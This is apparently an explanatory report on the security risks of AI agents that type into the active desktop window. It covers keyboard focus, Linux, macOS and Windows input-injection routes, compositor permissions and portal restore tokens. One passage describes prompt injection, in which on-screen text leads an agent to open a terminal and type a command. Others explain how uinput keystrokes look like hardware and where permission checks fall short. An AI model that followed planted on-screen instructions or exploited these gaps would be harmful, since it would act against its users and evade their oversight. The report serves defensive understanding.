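# Security risks of AI agents that type into the active window of a desktop

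## What does it mean for an AI agent to type into the active window?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates programs through their graphical interface, usually by reading screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard input. It can fill in forms, change settings or work through spreadsheets in programs that weren't designed for automation. When it types, it sends key events to the desktop, which delivers them to the active window, which is whichever one has keyboard focus at that moment. This is normally the window the agent is working in, but it can be another one. Text that is harmless in a search box may run as a command in a terminal or be sent to a colleague in a chat program.

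### Windows and keyboard focus

A desktop can show many windows at once, but keystrokes usually go to only one of them. This is the active window, and it is said to have keyboard focus. Most desktops mark it with a brighter title bar, and a blinking text cursor shows which field inside the window will receive the text. Focus moves when the user clicks on another window or presses a shortcut such as Alt+Tab. It can also move without any action by the user, for example when a program opens a dialog box.

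Linux programs display windows and receive input through one of two systems, the older X11 or the newer Wayland. On a Wayland desktop, a single program called the compositor draws all the windows and decides which one receives each input event. macOS and Windows have their own components that do this. Wayland also isolates programs more strictly than X11 does, so an application cannot see or interact with another application's windows. The PyPI page for *Deskwright*, a Linux tool for agents, calls this restriction deliberate and good.

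A mouse click has a position, which the compositor uses to find the window under it. A keystroke event records which key went down or up but has no position, so the compositor sends it to the window that has focus. People hardly notice this because they watch the screen as they type and stop when the letters appear in the wrong place, but an agent looks at the screen only occasionally.

### The agent's loop

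Suppose a user asks an agent to enter a delivery address in a supplier's ordering program. The language model cannot act on the desktop directly, so ordinary software, which developers call the harness, captures the screen and carries out the model's requests. The harness sends the model a screenshot. The model finds the field labelled "Street" and returns two requests, one to click on the field and one to type the street name. The harness turns these into input events and sends back a new screenshot. The model checks that the street name is in the right place, moves on to the postcode, and at the end clicks the button that submits the form.

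OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the company's guide for developers, describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The harness carries out the actions the model requests, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting them. Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop", which its 2025 documentation defined as the repetition of tool request and tool result without input from the user. An agent filling in a form may therefore make dozens of clicks and text entries that no person has reviewed beforehand.

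In an example from OpenAI's current guide, the model searches for penguins by requesting a left click at coordinates 405, 157 and then a "type" action that contains only the word "penguin". The type action doesn't specify a window, program or text box, so the text reaches the search box because the click put the focus there. If the click misses, or another window takes the focus between the two actions, the word goes somewhere else. A harness that only sends the events would report no error, because it did send them, so the model can detect the mistake only from the next screenshot.

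How often that screenshot comes depends on the harness. In the penguin example, the harness runs every action in the list before it captures the screen again. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI now recommends having the model write a short program instead, using a library such as PyAutoGUI, which moves the mouse and presses keys from Python code. One call can then contain loops and conditions as well as single actions, and the guide recommends checking the screen after a short group of actions.

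The model also sees a less detailed picture of the screen than a person does. When users start Claude from a terminal, the software shrinks every screenshot before the model receives it, according to Anthropic's guide *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. A 16-inch MacBook Pro captures 3456 by 2234 pixels, and the model gets roughly 1372 by 887. Anthropic advises users to enlarge text or controls that become too small to read. A text cursor one or two pixels wide may well disappear, and it is often the only visible sign of which field has the focus.

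### Why use the keyboard at all

The developers of these agents prefer more direct methods to controlling the screen. Many programs offer an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that other programs can use to control them directly. Others have a tool server, a program that gives a model a list of named operations, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Where one of these exists, it is faster and more exact than clicking. Claude, Anthropic's model, tries a tool server first, then the shell (the program that runs typed commands), then a browser extension. It uses the screen only when none of these will do, because Anthropic regards screen control as the broadest and slowest method. OpenAI's *Computer Use* page similarly advises users of its coding assistant, Codex, to prefer a plugin or tool server for data and repeated operations, and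 to use the screen when the task depends on what the interface looks like.

Much software has no API. Anthropic gives design tools, control panels for hardware and phone simulators as examples, and Search Engine Journal, reporting on Google's version, adds old business applications. An agent can operate these programs only through the screen and keyboard. A developer also needs to build a typing tool only once, because it works with any program that accepts text, including programs written decades before the agent, while a conventional integration works only with the commands of one particular service. Glama's directory entry for *desktop-mcp*, a small tool server for Linux, lists eleven tools for the whole desktop and describes the one for text as "Type into the focused element".

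That generality makes typing harder to supervise than the other methods. When an agent calls a shell, the string goes only to the shell, so anyone reading it can treat it as a command. When it calls an API, it names the service and the operation, such as adding an event to a calendar. A program that supervises the agent can read the destination in either call and refuse it before anything happens. With a typed string, the program sees only the text. Typing "yes" and pressing Enter could answer a harmless question or confirm the deletion of a folder, depending on the state of the desktop when the keys arrive, and the call does not include that state.

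The basic typing action has no destination unless a developer chooses to add one. Deskwright's typing tool checks the focus before it types, and another Deskwright tool writes text directly into a named field without using the keyboard.

### The wrong text, and the right text in the wrong window

In this report, "payload" means any string of keys that an agent types, whether the user intended it, the model produced it by mistake or an attacker planted it. Security writers often use the word only for the harmful part of an attack, but this report uses it more broadly because an innocent string can also do damage.

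Planted payloads come mainly through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen in the same input, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish an instruction from text that only looks like one. In the delivery example, the supplier's notes could contain an instruction to open a terminal and type a certain command. OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and never to let text in a page or document grant permission. Anthropic reports that Claude checks each action and flags possible injections from on-screen content. Neither company presents these measures as a complete solution, and both add other limits, such as restrictions on which apps the agent may use.

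An agent can type the wrong text, either because an attacker planted a command or because the agent made a mistake, such as misreading a postcode. It can also type the right text into the wrong window. For example, if a chat window comes to the front before the agent types a street address the user wanted entered, the address could go to a customer. OpenAI evidently expects this to happen occasionally, since it tells users on its Codex page to cancel the task if the agent "starts interacting with the wrong window". It gives no figure for how often this happens.

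Even a correctly aimed click can fail to move the focus. The developer of desktop-mcp found a related problem on COSMIC, one of the newer Linux desktops. When the tool pressed the mouse button 30 milliseconds after moving the pointer, the target button lit up but did not activate. It worked with a delay of 250 milliseconds. The test covered only buttons, not text fields, on one machine. But if a text field ignored such a click, the focus would presumably stay in the previous field, and the agent would type its text there.

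A defence against one of these two failures can be useless against the other. A filter that looks for dangerous commands will rightly let a password through, since a password is only a problem if it lands in the wrong place. Checking that the intended window has the focus won't stop a planted command if that window is a terminal. The damage can also be done before anyone presses Enter. OpenAI's guide sensibly counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, since a web page can read a field's contents while the user is still filling it in.

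### Who offers such agents in late 2026

Anthropic has built computer use into its Claude desktop app for macOS and Windows. The terminal version runs only on macOS, as a research preview for paying subscribers. On macOS 15 or later, according to Anthropic's safety guide, Claude works by default in background windows rather than the user's active window, without taking over the pointer or keyboard. It asks for permission the first time in a session that a task needs the full screen.

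Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reports that OpenAI brought computer use to the Codex app on macOS in April 2026 and then to Windows 11. On macOS, OpenAI suggests giving Codex a task to run in the background while the user works on something else. Codex on Windows works on the active desktop and cannot run in the background of the same session, according to OpenAI's release notes, quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026). The user and the agent there share one pointer and one keyboard focus. OpenAI has since folded Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an ordinary use as filling in forms on sites where the user is already signed in.

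Search Engine Journal reported that Google moved computer use from a specialised model into Gemini 3.5 Flash so that developers can build agents for browsers, apps and desktop programs. Google advises running these agents in a virtual machine, a container or a browser profile with few permissions. It warns that a model may meet "untrusted content on screens or make errors in executing actions", which is fairly close to the distinction drawn above.

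On Linux, Anthropic released a beta of its desktop app in the summer of 2026 without computer use, as IT Brief New Zealand noted at the time. Anthropic's documentation for the beta still lists app and screen control as unavailable on Linux. OpenAI followed on 11 August with a preview for Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora, which Sneddon (2026) describes in *ChatGPT desktop app is now available for Linux (in preview)*. It also lacked Computer Use, which a later release is meant to add, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT's Linux app is live, just not on the download page*. No news report had announced that release by early October 2026, so it does not seem to have arrived by then.

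AI agents can operate a Linux desktop. The environment that Anthropic described for developers in 2025 was a sandboxed one, drawn on a virtual X11 display that no user was sitting at. A real Wayland desktop is harder to operate. desktop-mcp's developer lists several difficulties, including the lack of any Wayland protocol for finding the pointer or listing another program's windows. It is unknown whether Anthropic and OpenAI are waiting for the same reasons.

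Volunteers have filled the gap with tool servers that connect Claude Code, Codex or another agent to the real desktop. pi.dev's *computer-use-linux* advertises support for GNOME, KDE Plasma, Sway and several other desktops. Deskwright (version 0.1.1, 1 September 2026) is for GNOME on Wayland, and its developer has verified it on one GNOME release. The developer of desktop-mcp has tested it only on COSMIC, recommends the official products wherever they exist, and advises users to treat a session "as if you had handed someone your keyboard".

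## How does an injected keystroke reach an application?

Suppose the agent filling in the delivery form asks its harness to type "12 Queen Street". The harness has to use input injection, which means sending key or pointer events from software so that programs treat them as a person's input. Each key event covers only one key, so the harness sends the address to the desktop one key at a time. Linux has several entry points for these events, most of them in the program that manages the display and one below it, in the kernel. macOS and Windows each have one main set of functions for sending them. The routes differ in how reliably they produce the right letters and in which software can detect that no person pressed a key. On every route, the usual call has no field for the window that should receive the text.

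### From text to keys

A keyboard sends numbers rather than letters. Each number, called a keycode, stands for a position on the keyboard. On Linux, the key to the right of Tab has keycode 16, which programmers write as KEY_Q. The desktop looks up the keycode in a keymap, a table of what each key means in the user's layout, and gets a symbol called a keysym. Keycode 16 gives "q" with a US layout and "a" with a French one. Modifier keys such as Shift and Ctrl also change the result.

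A typing tool has to reverse this process, converting text into key events. The manual of ydotool, a command-line tool for Linux, gives an example in which "LOL" becomes eight events. The tool presses left Shift (code 42), presses and releases L (38), O (24) and L (38) in turn, and then releases Shift.

Because the events travel separately, the desktop routes each one individually. xdotool, a similar tool for X11, waits 12 milliseconds between keystrokes by default, so the 15 characters of "12 Queen Street" take about a fifth of a second and a 500-character message takes six seconds. If the focus moves during that time, the first part of the message goes to one window and the rest to another.

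### XTEST on X11

On X11, a program called the X server receives keyboard events and passes them to other programs. The XTEST extension lets a program ask the server to simulate these events. According to Drake's *XTEST Extension Protocol*, it was designed to be the minimum needed to test the X11 server completely without a person at the keyboard. Automation tools later adopted it. On a virtual X11 display like the one Anthropic described for developers, a harness can run `xdotool type '12 Queen Street'`, and xdotool uses XTEST to simulate the keystrokes.

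For each key press and release, xdotool sends the server an XTestFakeInput request containing the event type, the keycode and an optional delay in milliseconds. The request also has a `root` field, which identifies the root window, the background that covers a whole screen, and not a destination for the keystroke. The server reads this field only for pointer movements, and it also ignores the request's two coordinate fields for a key press.

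The server then processes the event, in Drake's words, "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred". So the keystroke goes wherever one from the physical keyboard would have gone at that moment, normally the window with focus.

### The virtual keyboard protocol

Wayland's core protocol has no request for emulated input. Many compositors add one through the virtual keyboard protocol, an extension whose full name is virtual-keyboard-unstable-v1. The command-line tool wtype, which its developer describes as "xdotool type for wayland", relies on it. wayland.app's *Virtual keyboard* documents the requests and all their arguments. A program makes them in roughly this order:

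1. `create_virtual_keyboard(seat, id)` creates the keyboard and attaches it to a seat, Wayland's name for the group of input devices that one user works with. The `id` is only a label for the new keyboard. This is also the point at which a compositor can turn away a program it doesn't trust.
2. `keymap(format, fd, size)` gives the compositor a keymap. The arguments are the format of the table, a reference to the file that contains it, and its size in bytes.
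3. `key(time, key, state)` presses or releases a key. The arguments are a timestamp in milliseconds, the keycode and whether the key is now down or up.
4. `modifiers(mods_depressed, mods_latched, mods_locked, group)` reports which modifiers the keyboard is holding down, which apply only to the next key and which are locked, as with Caps Lock. The `group` is the layout in use.

The program must send the keymap before the other two requests. It sends `modifiers` whenever the state of the modifier keys changes, so to type a capital Q, it sends `modifiers` before the key. None of the arguments specifies a window, a program or a text field. The seat is the closest thing to a destination, but an ordinary desktop has only one, which all its windows share.

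This route is unusual because the second request lets the program supply its own keymap. wtype uses this to type characters that ordinary keyboards lack, such as ∇. It creates a keymap containing the characters it needs and submits it to the compositor, which distributes it to the receiving programs, so the layout of the user's physical keyboard doesn't matter. Vetter (2020), in *wtype*, notes that the method breaks under Xwayland, the component that runs older X11 programs on a Wayland desktop, because X11 limits how many pairs of keycode and symbol a keymap can hold.

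### uinput

uinput is the Linux kernel interface that lets a program create a software keyboard or mouse. It sits below the compositor, at the level where real hardware connects. In the example code in the Linux kernel's *uinput module*, a program opens the file `/dev/uinput`, declares which keys its keyboard will have and fills in a bus type, a vendor number, a product number and a name. The program can choose all of these. The keyboard in the example identifies itself as a USB device, although there is nothing in any USB port.

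The kernel then creates a device file for the new keyboard, as it would for a physical one. To press the space bar, the example writes four records: key down, end of report, key up, end of report. Each record holds a type, a code, a value and a timestamp, though the kernel ignores the timestamp the program supplies. A record has no field for a target window, and the kernel doesn't manage windows. The compositor reads the records as it would any keyboard's, applies a keymap and sends the key to the focused window.

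Keystrokes injected through uinput, which is part of the Linux kernel, can also reach beyond the graphical desktop. One example for ydotool, which uses uinput, presses Ctrl+Alt+F1 to switch from the desktop to a text console, waits two seconds and types a line of text there. ydotool also works on X11, on Wayland and in programs that draw straight to the screen.

The graphical desktop needs a moment to detect a new keyboard, and keys sent before then can get lost. The example in the kernel documentation therefore pauses for a second after creating the device. ydotool avoids the problem with a background service that keeps one virtual keyboard connected.

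AutoKey, an automation program from the X11 era, switched to uinput for typing in its Wayland version. uinput cannot find or move windows, and Wayland has no common interface for doing so, so AutoKey's developers had to write an extension for GNOME and generate scripts for KDE. An agent tool that types through uinput likewise needs a second, desktop-specific channel to detect which window has the focus.

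### libei and the RemoteDesktop portal

libei is a library and protocol for sending emulated input to a compositor. Hutterer (2020), in *RFC*, proposed it so that tools like xdotool could work on Wayland, but through a channel separate from the one for physical devices. One half of the software runs in the program that sends the keys and the other half in the compositor, which therefore knows that the input is emulated and, in principle, which program it comes from. For programs outside a sandbox, Hutterer cautioned, any information about their identity is unreliable.

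A program that injects keystrokes usually starts with a portal, a desktop service through which it asks the user for a capability such as remote control. In *Wayland client and synthetic input* (2025), Ådahl recommended this route first to a beginner who wanted to build an input tool. He added that whether it works depends on the desktop's portal software.

Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* lists the arguments of the portal's own calls for key events. `NotifyKeyboardKeycode(session_handle, options, keycode, state)` takes the identifier of the remote-control session, a set of options, the keycode and whether the key is down or up. `NotifyKeyboardKeysym` takes a symbol instead of the keycode. Neither call has an argument for a window, whereas the corresponding call for the pointer, `NotifyPointerMotionAbsolute`, takes a video stream of the screen and a position within it.

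These calls travel over D-Bus, the messaging system for Linux desktop programs. Hutterer complains in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals* that every event woke at least four processes. Since 2023, a program has been able to call `ConnectToEIS` instead, which connects it directly to the compositor's half of libei. After that, the `Notify` calls return an error, and all input has to use the new connection. According to the libei README, the portal "has no further influence" from then on, so it can no longer check each key.

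Over the direct connection, the compositor offers the program a virtual keyboard, and the program presses keys on it with the `key(key, state)` request from libei's *ei_keyboard* interface. The compositor feeds these events into the same internal path as events from physical keyboards and sends them to the focused window.

Old X11 tools can use this route without code changes. Since version 23.2.0, when an X11 program on a Wayland desktop sends an XTEST request, Xwayland asks the portal for permission and then forwards the keys through libei. In *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure*, the maintainer of xdotool compares this chain to a Rube Goldberg device, though he praises libei's documentation and code. It worked for him on GNOME 48, except that a permission prompt kept coming back.

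### What the receiving program sees

On Wayland, all of these routes end with the compositor sending a key event to the focused surface. A surface is the area that a program draws into, and it normally corresponds to one window. The event contains a serial number, a time, a keycode and whether the key went down or up. It does not identify the keyboard or program that produced it.

According to libei's *EI Protocol documentation*, the compositor can distinguish emulated events from physical ones, so it can control which events a program may emulate and when. To the Wayland programs that receive them, emulated events are "indistinguishable from real devices", so these programs can't single out injected keys and refuse them. A terminal can't use key events to accept commands only from a person's own keyboard, and a browser showing a payment page can't limit its input this way either.

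X11 has a call, separate from XTEST, that sends a key to one specified window, and the server flags every event sent that way. According to xdotool's manual, many programs check the flag and reject the event. The terminal program xterm has a menu option to allow such events. Keys sent through XTEST don't have the flag.

Only the compositor can therefore refuse an emulated key. libei's README suggests that the compositor could discard emulated keys while a password prompt has the focus, or pause all emulated devices while the screen is locked. Such rules would be quite useful against an agent that types into the wrong window, because only the compositor can identify both the source of a key and the window that will receive it. But libei's documentation does not require a compositor to have such rules, and Hutterer called his own two examples, one of which was suspending emulated input during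 a password prompt, "made-up".

uinput gives the compositor much less to go on. libei's README describes uinput devices as effectively identical to physical ones, and a compositor that looked at the device's name or vendor number would be reading what the injecting program had written there. A rule against emulated keys in password prompts could easily miss keys that arrive this way. An agent tool that moves from libei to uinput because the setup is more convenient also gives up most of the compositor's ability to supervise it.

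### Wrong layouts and held keys

Keys that reach the right window can still produce the wrong text. If a tool assumes a US keyboard and the desktop uses a French layout, "12 Queen Street" becomes "&é Aueen Street". On a German layout, which swaps Y and Z, "yes" becomes "zes". The model has no access to the keycodes, so it can't detect the error from its own request.

How often an injected keystroke produces the wrong character depends on which program controls the keymap. Tools that use uinput are the most prone to this error, because they send key positions and have to assume which layout the compositor will apply. The warning from dotool's developer is that this uinput tool "will type gobbledygook" if its layout differs from the desktop's, so users can set the layout by hand. ydotool doesn't recognise custom layouts, but one workaround is to assign layouts to individual keyboards in the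 Sway compositor's settings. xdotool can assign a missing symbol to an unused keycode, but its manual still lists occasional wrong characters on non-US keyboards as a known bug.

With libei, the compositor can tell the program which keymap it uses, and the program must then choose the right keycodes. Hutterer, in *libei and keysym/text events*, writes that this has produced a "variety of differently-wrong implementations". Version 1.6, released in May 2026, therefore lets the program send a symbol, such as "Q", or a piece of text directly, and the compositor works out how to deliver it. The text request, defined in libei's *ei_text*, takes only a string of at most 254 characters, which the compositor may pass to the receiving program without simulating any keys. Hutterer expected compositors to support these requests in their next version or the one after. This should prevent most layout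 errors, but text can still go to the wrong window, because the new requests don't specify a window either.

Held modifier keys can do more damage than a wrong keyboard layout. In the simplest case, described in xdotool's manual, the command to press "a" produces "A" if the user is holding Shift. If the user is holding Ctrl, letters become shortcuts instead of text. In most browsers on Linux, the "n" in "Queen" would open a new window. That window would take the focus, so the "t" and "r" in "Street" would then open a tab and reload a page there. The agent would lose both the address and the form, even though the text it asked to type was correct. Interference from held keys is most likely when the user and the agent share one desktop, as they do with Codex on Windows.

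xdotool has an option, `--clearmodifiers`, that deals with part of the problem. It asks the X server which modifiers are down, sends a "key up" for each, types the text and then sends a "key down" to restore them. But the user may have let go of Shift while xdotool was typing. The last step would then press a key that nobody is holding, and whatever anyone typed next would come out in capitals.

A program that uses only libei can't copy this method, according to the library's README, because the windowing system doesn't expose the modifier state. The protocol does have an event that the compositor sends when a modifier or the layout changes on the emulated keyboard. The sending program must account for the change in the keys it sends next, but the wrong keys may already have arrived.

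An agent can also cause the problem itself. Closing a window with Alt+F4 takes four events in ydotool: Alt down, F4 down, F4 up, Alt up. If the harness crashes before the last event, Alt may stay down. wtype avoids this because the compositor destroys its virtual keyboard and releases every key when the program ends. ydotool's virtual keyboard belongs to a background service that keeps running, so a key left down would presumably stay down until something released it.

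### macOS and Windows

On macOS, a program creates a key event by calling `CGEventCreateKeyboardEvent` with an event source, a keycode and whether the key is down. It then passes the event to `CGEventPost`, along with the point in the system's input stream where the event should enter. Neither function takes a window as an argument, and the event goes to the active application as if it came from the keyboard. Another function sends events to a single process. The program can attach characters to an event so that the resulting text depends less on the keyboard layout, but some applications ignore these characters and use the keycode.

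On Windows, programs inject keystrokes with `SendInput`, which takes a list of events. Each keyboard event holds a key code, a hardware scan code, flags, a timestamp and an extra data field. One of the flags lets the program send a character instead of a key. Windows inserts the list into the input stream without letting other keystrokes in between, so a user typing at the same time can't scramble a word that the agent sends as one list. However, `SendInput` doesn't release keys that are already down, so a held Ctrl causes the same problem as on Linux.

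Windows and macOS both attach information about an event's origin that other programs can read. Windows marks injected keys, and a program can check for the mark by installing a low-level keyboard hook, which sees keys before they reach their destination. A macOS event can carry the identifier of the process that posted it. Applications on these systems therefore have some way to recognise injected input, which Wayland applications lack, but they have to check for it themselves.

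### The routes compared

| Route | Where the event enters | Who can recognise it as synthetic | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTEST (xdotool) | X server | The X server; the ordinary key event has no mark | X11 desktops; GNOME and KDE on Wayland through Xwayland, the portal and libei |
| Virtual keyboard protocol (wtype) | Compositor, as a Wayland request | The compositor | Sway, Hyprland, COSMIC, niri and others; not GNOME or KDE |
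| uinput (ydotool) | Linux kernel | The kernel; to the compositor it looks like hardware | Any Linux desktop, and text consoles |
| Portal `Notify` calls | Portal, which passes it to the compositor | The portal and the compositor | Desktops whose portal supports remote control, including GNOME and KDE |
| libei | Compositor, through a separate channel | The compositor, which also knows which connection sent it | GNOME and KDE; not planned for wlroots as of 2024 |
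| CGEvent | macOS input stream | macOS, and programs that inspect the event's source | macOS |
| SendInput | Windows input stream | Windows, and programs that check for the injected mark | Windows |

Sixteen of the 22 compositors in wayland.app's support table implement the virtual keyboard protocol, including Sway, Hyprland, COSMIC and niri. The protocol is less useful to an agent developer than that count suggests, because it is missing from Mutter and KWin, the compositors of the two most widely used Linux desktops, GNOME and KDE Plasma.

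libei's support is close to the reverse. In 2024 the *Tracking issue for portal support* recorded finished work for Mutter, an open issue for KDE and no plans for wlroots, the library on which Sway and several smaller compositors build. KDE has evidently caught up since, because xdotool's maintainer found that XTEST requests there now lead to a remote-control prompt. A developer who wants one agent tool for all of these desktops has to write both versions or fall back on uinput. uinput works everywhere once the program has access to the device file, and it is also the route on which the compositor can tell least about where the keys came from.

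## Who may inject keystrokes, and what does the permission cover?

Who may inject keystrokes depends on the route. X11 allows any connected program to do it, and uinput allows any program that can write to its device file. The portal shows a dialog asking the user for permission. Compositors that offer the virtual keyboard protocol are supposed to reject untrusted programs, but Sway and Hyprland accept ordinary programs without asking the user. On all of these routes, a program with access may type into any window, including windows that open later.

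### X11 and uinput

On X11, a program must connect to the X server to draw anything, and once connected it can also send XTEST requests to simulate keystrokes. A calculator could therefore type into a terminal. The X server can restrict programs in principle. The *XACE Spec* defines hooks where an extension can check a program's access, and it grew out of an older extension that divided programs into trusted and untrusted. On an ordinary desktop, however, all local programs connect as trusted.

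This does little harm on the virtual X11 display that Anthropic described for developers, where the agent's own tools are almost the only programs running. On a person's own X11 desktop, any program the user starts can inject keystrokes just as the agent does.

uinput relies on file permissions. `/dev/uinput` normally belongs to root, the administrator account, so an ordinary program can't open it. People who want to use a uinput tool either run it as root or install a udev rule, a line of configuration that sets the permissions of a device file. A typical rule looks like this:

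`KERNEL=="uinput", GROUP="input", MODE="0660"`

The rule gives every member of the `input` group read and write access, and the user then joins that group. Group membership applies to the whole account, so after the next login every program the user starts can create a virtual keyboard, even if it is unrelated to the agent. On most distributions the `input` group can also read the device files of the physical keyboards, so the same programs could record the user's passwords. The rule stays in place until someone deletes it, even if the user has removed the agent.

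ydotool's background service adds another way in. The service holds the access to `/dev/uinput`, and any program that can send it commands can type through it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it has a privilege, and someone who lacks that privilege can lead it to use it on their behalf.

### The "unauthorized" error

The virtual keyboard protocol has an `unauthorized` error. According to the protocol text on wayland.app, a compositor "should present an error when an untrusted client requests a new keyboard". The protocol doesn't define "untrusted", so each compositor needs its own definition.

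Wayland developers disagreed about this error before the protocol was final. Simon Ser (2018), replying to a draft on the Wayland mailing list, pointed out that Wayland errors indicate a bug in the program, and the standard library responds by aborting it. An automation program that wanted a virtual keyboard only as an optional feature would therefore crash if the compositor refused to provide one. But without an error, the program couldn't tell that the compositor had refused, because a request to create an object can't fail in any other way. Ser thought that few programs would need the protocol, so users could list them in the compositor's configuration. Alternatively, the compositor could give a trusted program a private connection and offer the protocol only on that connection.

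In *Support virtual keyboard protocol*, dcz-purism, who brought the protocol to wlroots, also regarded virtual keyboards as privileged and put the authorisation system into separate commits.

In 2024, the Hyprland compositor didn't enforce the error for unauthorized programs. Vaxry (2024), in *virtual-keyboard*, rewrote the compositor's virtual-keyboard code, and the new function for creating a keyboard never checks which program made the request. The only error it can return is for running out of memory.

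Hyprland now has a permission system, with pop-ups modelled on Android's. According to Hyprland's *Permissions*, it is off until the user enables it. Even then, screen capture defaults to "ask" and connecting a keyboard defaults to "allow", so a program would need the user's approval to see the screen but not to type. The documentation mentions malicious virtual keyboards as a reason to set the keyboard permission to "deny".

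Such a rule would be hard to write well. Hyprland matches keyboards by device name, not by the program behind them. A uinput tool sets its own device name, so it could copy the name of the user's physical keyboard. In Vaxry's 2024 code, all virtual keyboards started from one fixed name, so it would have been difficult to allow wtype and refuse another program.

Sway once tried to identify programs by their location on disk. An early security manual described how users could assign permissions to each executable, such as keyboard access for the screen locker and screen access for the screenshot tool. Drew DeVault removed the manual in May 2018. A path identifies an executable but not whoever started it, so if wtype has permission to inject keystrokes, any program can inject them by running wtype, which becomes a confused deputy.

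Since November 2023, Sway has hidden the virtual keyboard protocol from programs it knows to be sandboxed and offered it to all others. A comment in the source code marks a user-defined allow-list as still to do.

wtype does not run on KDE Plasma because KWin lacks the virtual-keyboard protocol. In *Implement the Wayland virtual-keyboard-unstable-v1 protocols to support tools like wtype*, Relma (2024) asked KDE to add it. The replies describe how KWin admits on-screen keyboards instead. The program's launcher file must contain the line `X-KDE-Wayland-VirtualKeyboard=true`, and the user then selects that keyboard in System Settings. This method gives the user a clear choice, but it is meant for keyboards with buttons to tap, and Relma didn't think it applied to a command-line tool.

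### What changes for sandboxed programs

Sway can recognise a sandboxed program through another Wayland extension, which Ser proposed for this purpose in *security-context*. A sandbox engine such as Flatpak, which packages and isolates Linux applications, opens a separate connection to the compositor and labels it. All programs inside the sandbox have to use this connection, and the compositor can withhold features from it. According to the protocol text in *client security context manager*, compositors should also stop a sandboxed program from creating another context, which might let it escape its restrictions.

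Phoronix's *Flatpak Lands Support For Wayland Security Context* reports that Flatpak has merged support for the Wayland security context extension. On the compositor side, *Add support for the Wayland security context protocol*, a change to the remote-display tool Waypipe, mentions KWin and Sway.

On Sway, a labelled program loses access to virtual keyboards, screen capture and the input-method protocol. Input methods let people write Chinese or Japanese, for example, and they insert finished text into other programs, which makes the protocol a less obvious way to inject text. *Document security considerations of protocols*, a request to Wayland's developers, lists an input-method protocol among those that would create a vulnerability if untrusted programs could use them.

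A newer compositor, Umbriel, goes further. Noctalia's *Sandboxed Wayland clients* explains that Umbriel withholds virtual input from sandboxed programs and hides every new protocol from them until the compositor's developers have reviewed it. Users can make exceptions for individual applications.

All of this protects the desktop only from programs that someone has put in a sandbox. Sway treats programs without a label as trusted, so an agent tool that the user starts from a terminal keeps full access and can create virtual keyboards.

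### The 2020 debate about libei

When Hutterer proposed libei in July 2020, he wanted the compositor to be able to refuse keys at any time. In his outline, a program connects, gives its name and requests a keyboard. Once the compositor agrees, it carries out each key press "or not, depending on context". It could suspend emulated input during a password prompt, but accept input from a software security key only during one. To apply different rules to the same prompt, the compositor would have to know which program is sending the keys.

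Vlad Zahorodnii replied that he didn't want just any application to be able to inject input, and he asked how a program like Synergy, which shares one keyboard and mouse between several computers, should authenticate itself.

Hutterer answered that it depends on whether the program runs in a sandbox. Flatpak gives each application an identifier that is "somewhat unfakable", and the portal can pass it on and remember the user's decision. For other programs, libei could supply details such as the command line that started the program, but nobody could verify them. He suggested passing them on as untrusted data and letting the compositor decide. Pekka Paalanen, another Wayland developer, liked the proposal and called the flexible way of connecting a good compromise.

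GNOME and KDE have since connected libei to the portal, so on those desktops it is mainly the user who decides, in a dialog, whether to admit a program. There has been less visible progress on suspending input. Flatpak's portal specification has no rule about password prompts or any other kind of window, so each compositor decides when to suspend input.

### The portal dialog, step by step

Suppose the agent with the delivery form runs on GNOME and uses the portal. Under version 2 of the specification, the harness goes through these steps:

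1. It calls `CreateSession` and receives a handle, an identifier for the remote-control session.
2. It calls `SelectDevices` to request a keyboard, a pointer, a touchscreen or a combination of them. If it doesn't specify any, it requests all of them. It can also include a setting called `persist_mode` and a token from an earlier session.
3. If the agent needs screenshots, the harness adds a request for screen content to the same session.
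4. It calls `Start`. The desktop then typically shows a dialog in which the user selects the devices and, if the harness asked for it, what to share of the screen.
5. The portal returns the list of devices that the user allowed. The harness can send keys only if the keyboard is on that list.

`persist_mode` determines how long the permission lasts. With 0, the default, it isn't kept for another session. With 1 it lasts as long as the application is running, and with 2 it lasts until someone explicitly revokes it.

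None of these steps limits which programs the agent may type into, so the user's approval covers all of them. According to GNOME's *Persistent remote desktop sessions*, the state saved for later sessions consists of the shared screen content, the types of device and two timestamps, with no list of permitted programs. If a user approves keyboard access in the morning so that the agent can fill in an order, and the session stays open, the same permission covers a terminal that the user opens in the afternoon.

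Screen sharing can be limited to a single window instead of a whole monitor, but the agent's keystrokes still go to whichever window has the focus. A careful user who shares only the ordering program might reasonably but wrongly think that the agent can't affect anything else. If a different window has the focus, the agent's screenshots won't show it.

Desktops also differ in how much choice the dialog offers. Ícaro (2024), in *Remote desktop session with share screen*, ran the same script on several versions of KDE Plasma. Version 5.24 had a separate checkbox for input. From 5.27 on, the dialog only listed screen sharing and input control together, so the user had to accept both or neither.

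### Restore tokens

A program that used `persist_mode` 1 or 2 doesn't have to show the dialog each time. After `Start`, the portal can give it a restore token, a string that the program stores and includes in its next `SelectDevices` call. The token should work only once. The portal invalidates it and issues a new one for the following session. If the old session can't be restored, for instance because a monitor is missing or the user has withdrawn the permission, the dialog appears again.

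Design notes hosted by KDE describe the process for screen sharing, which works much the same way. The shared portal software uses up the token and sends the saved settings to the desktop's own component, which never receives the token.

Making a token single-use limits what a thief can do with a copy. If the thief uses it first, the real program's copy no longer works, and the unexpected dialog that follows might alert the user.

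In practice, the tokens may not have been single-use. Sariputra (2024), in *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, noticed while testing KDE Connect that both GNOME and KDE seemed to return the same token every time. In Plasma 6.1.1, KDE's developers fixed the report's main problem, that permissions didn't survive a reboot, by correcting how KDE saved the list of devices. That fix didn't address the reuse of tokens, and it is unclear whether GNOME and KDE still reuse them. If the desktops' own components never receive the tokens, the cause is probably in the portal software that both share, so one change there could fix it for both.

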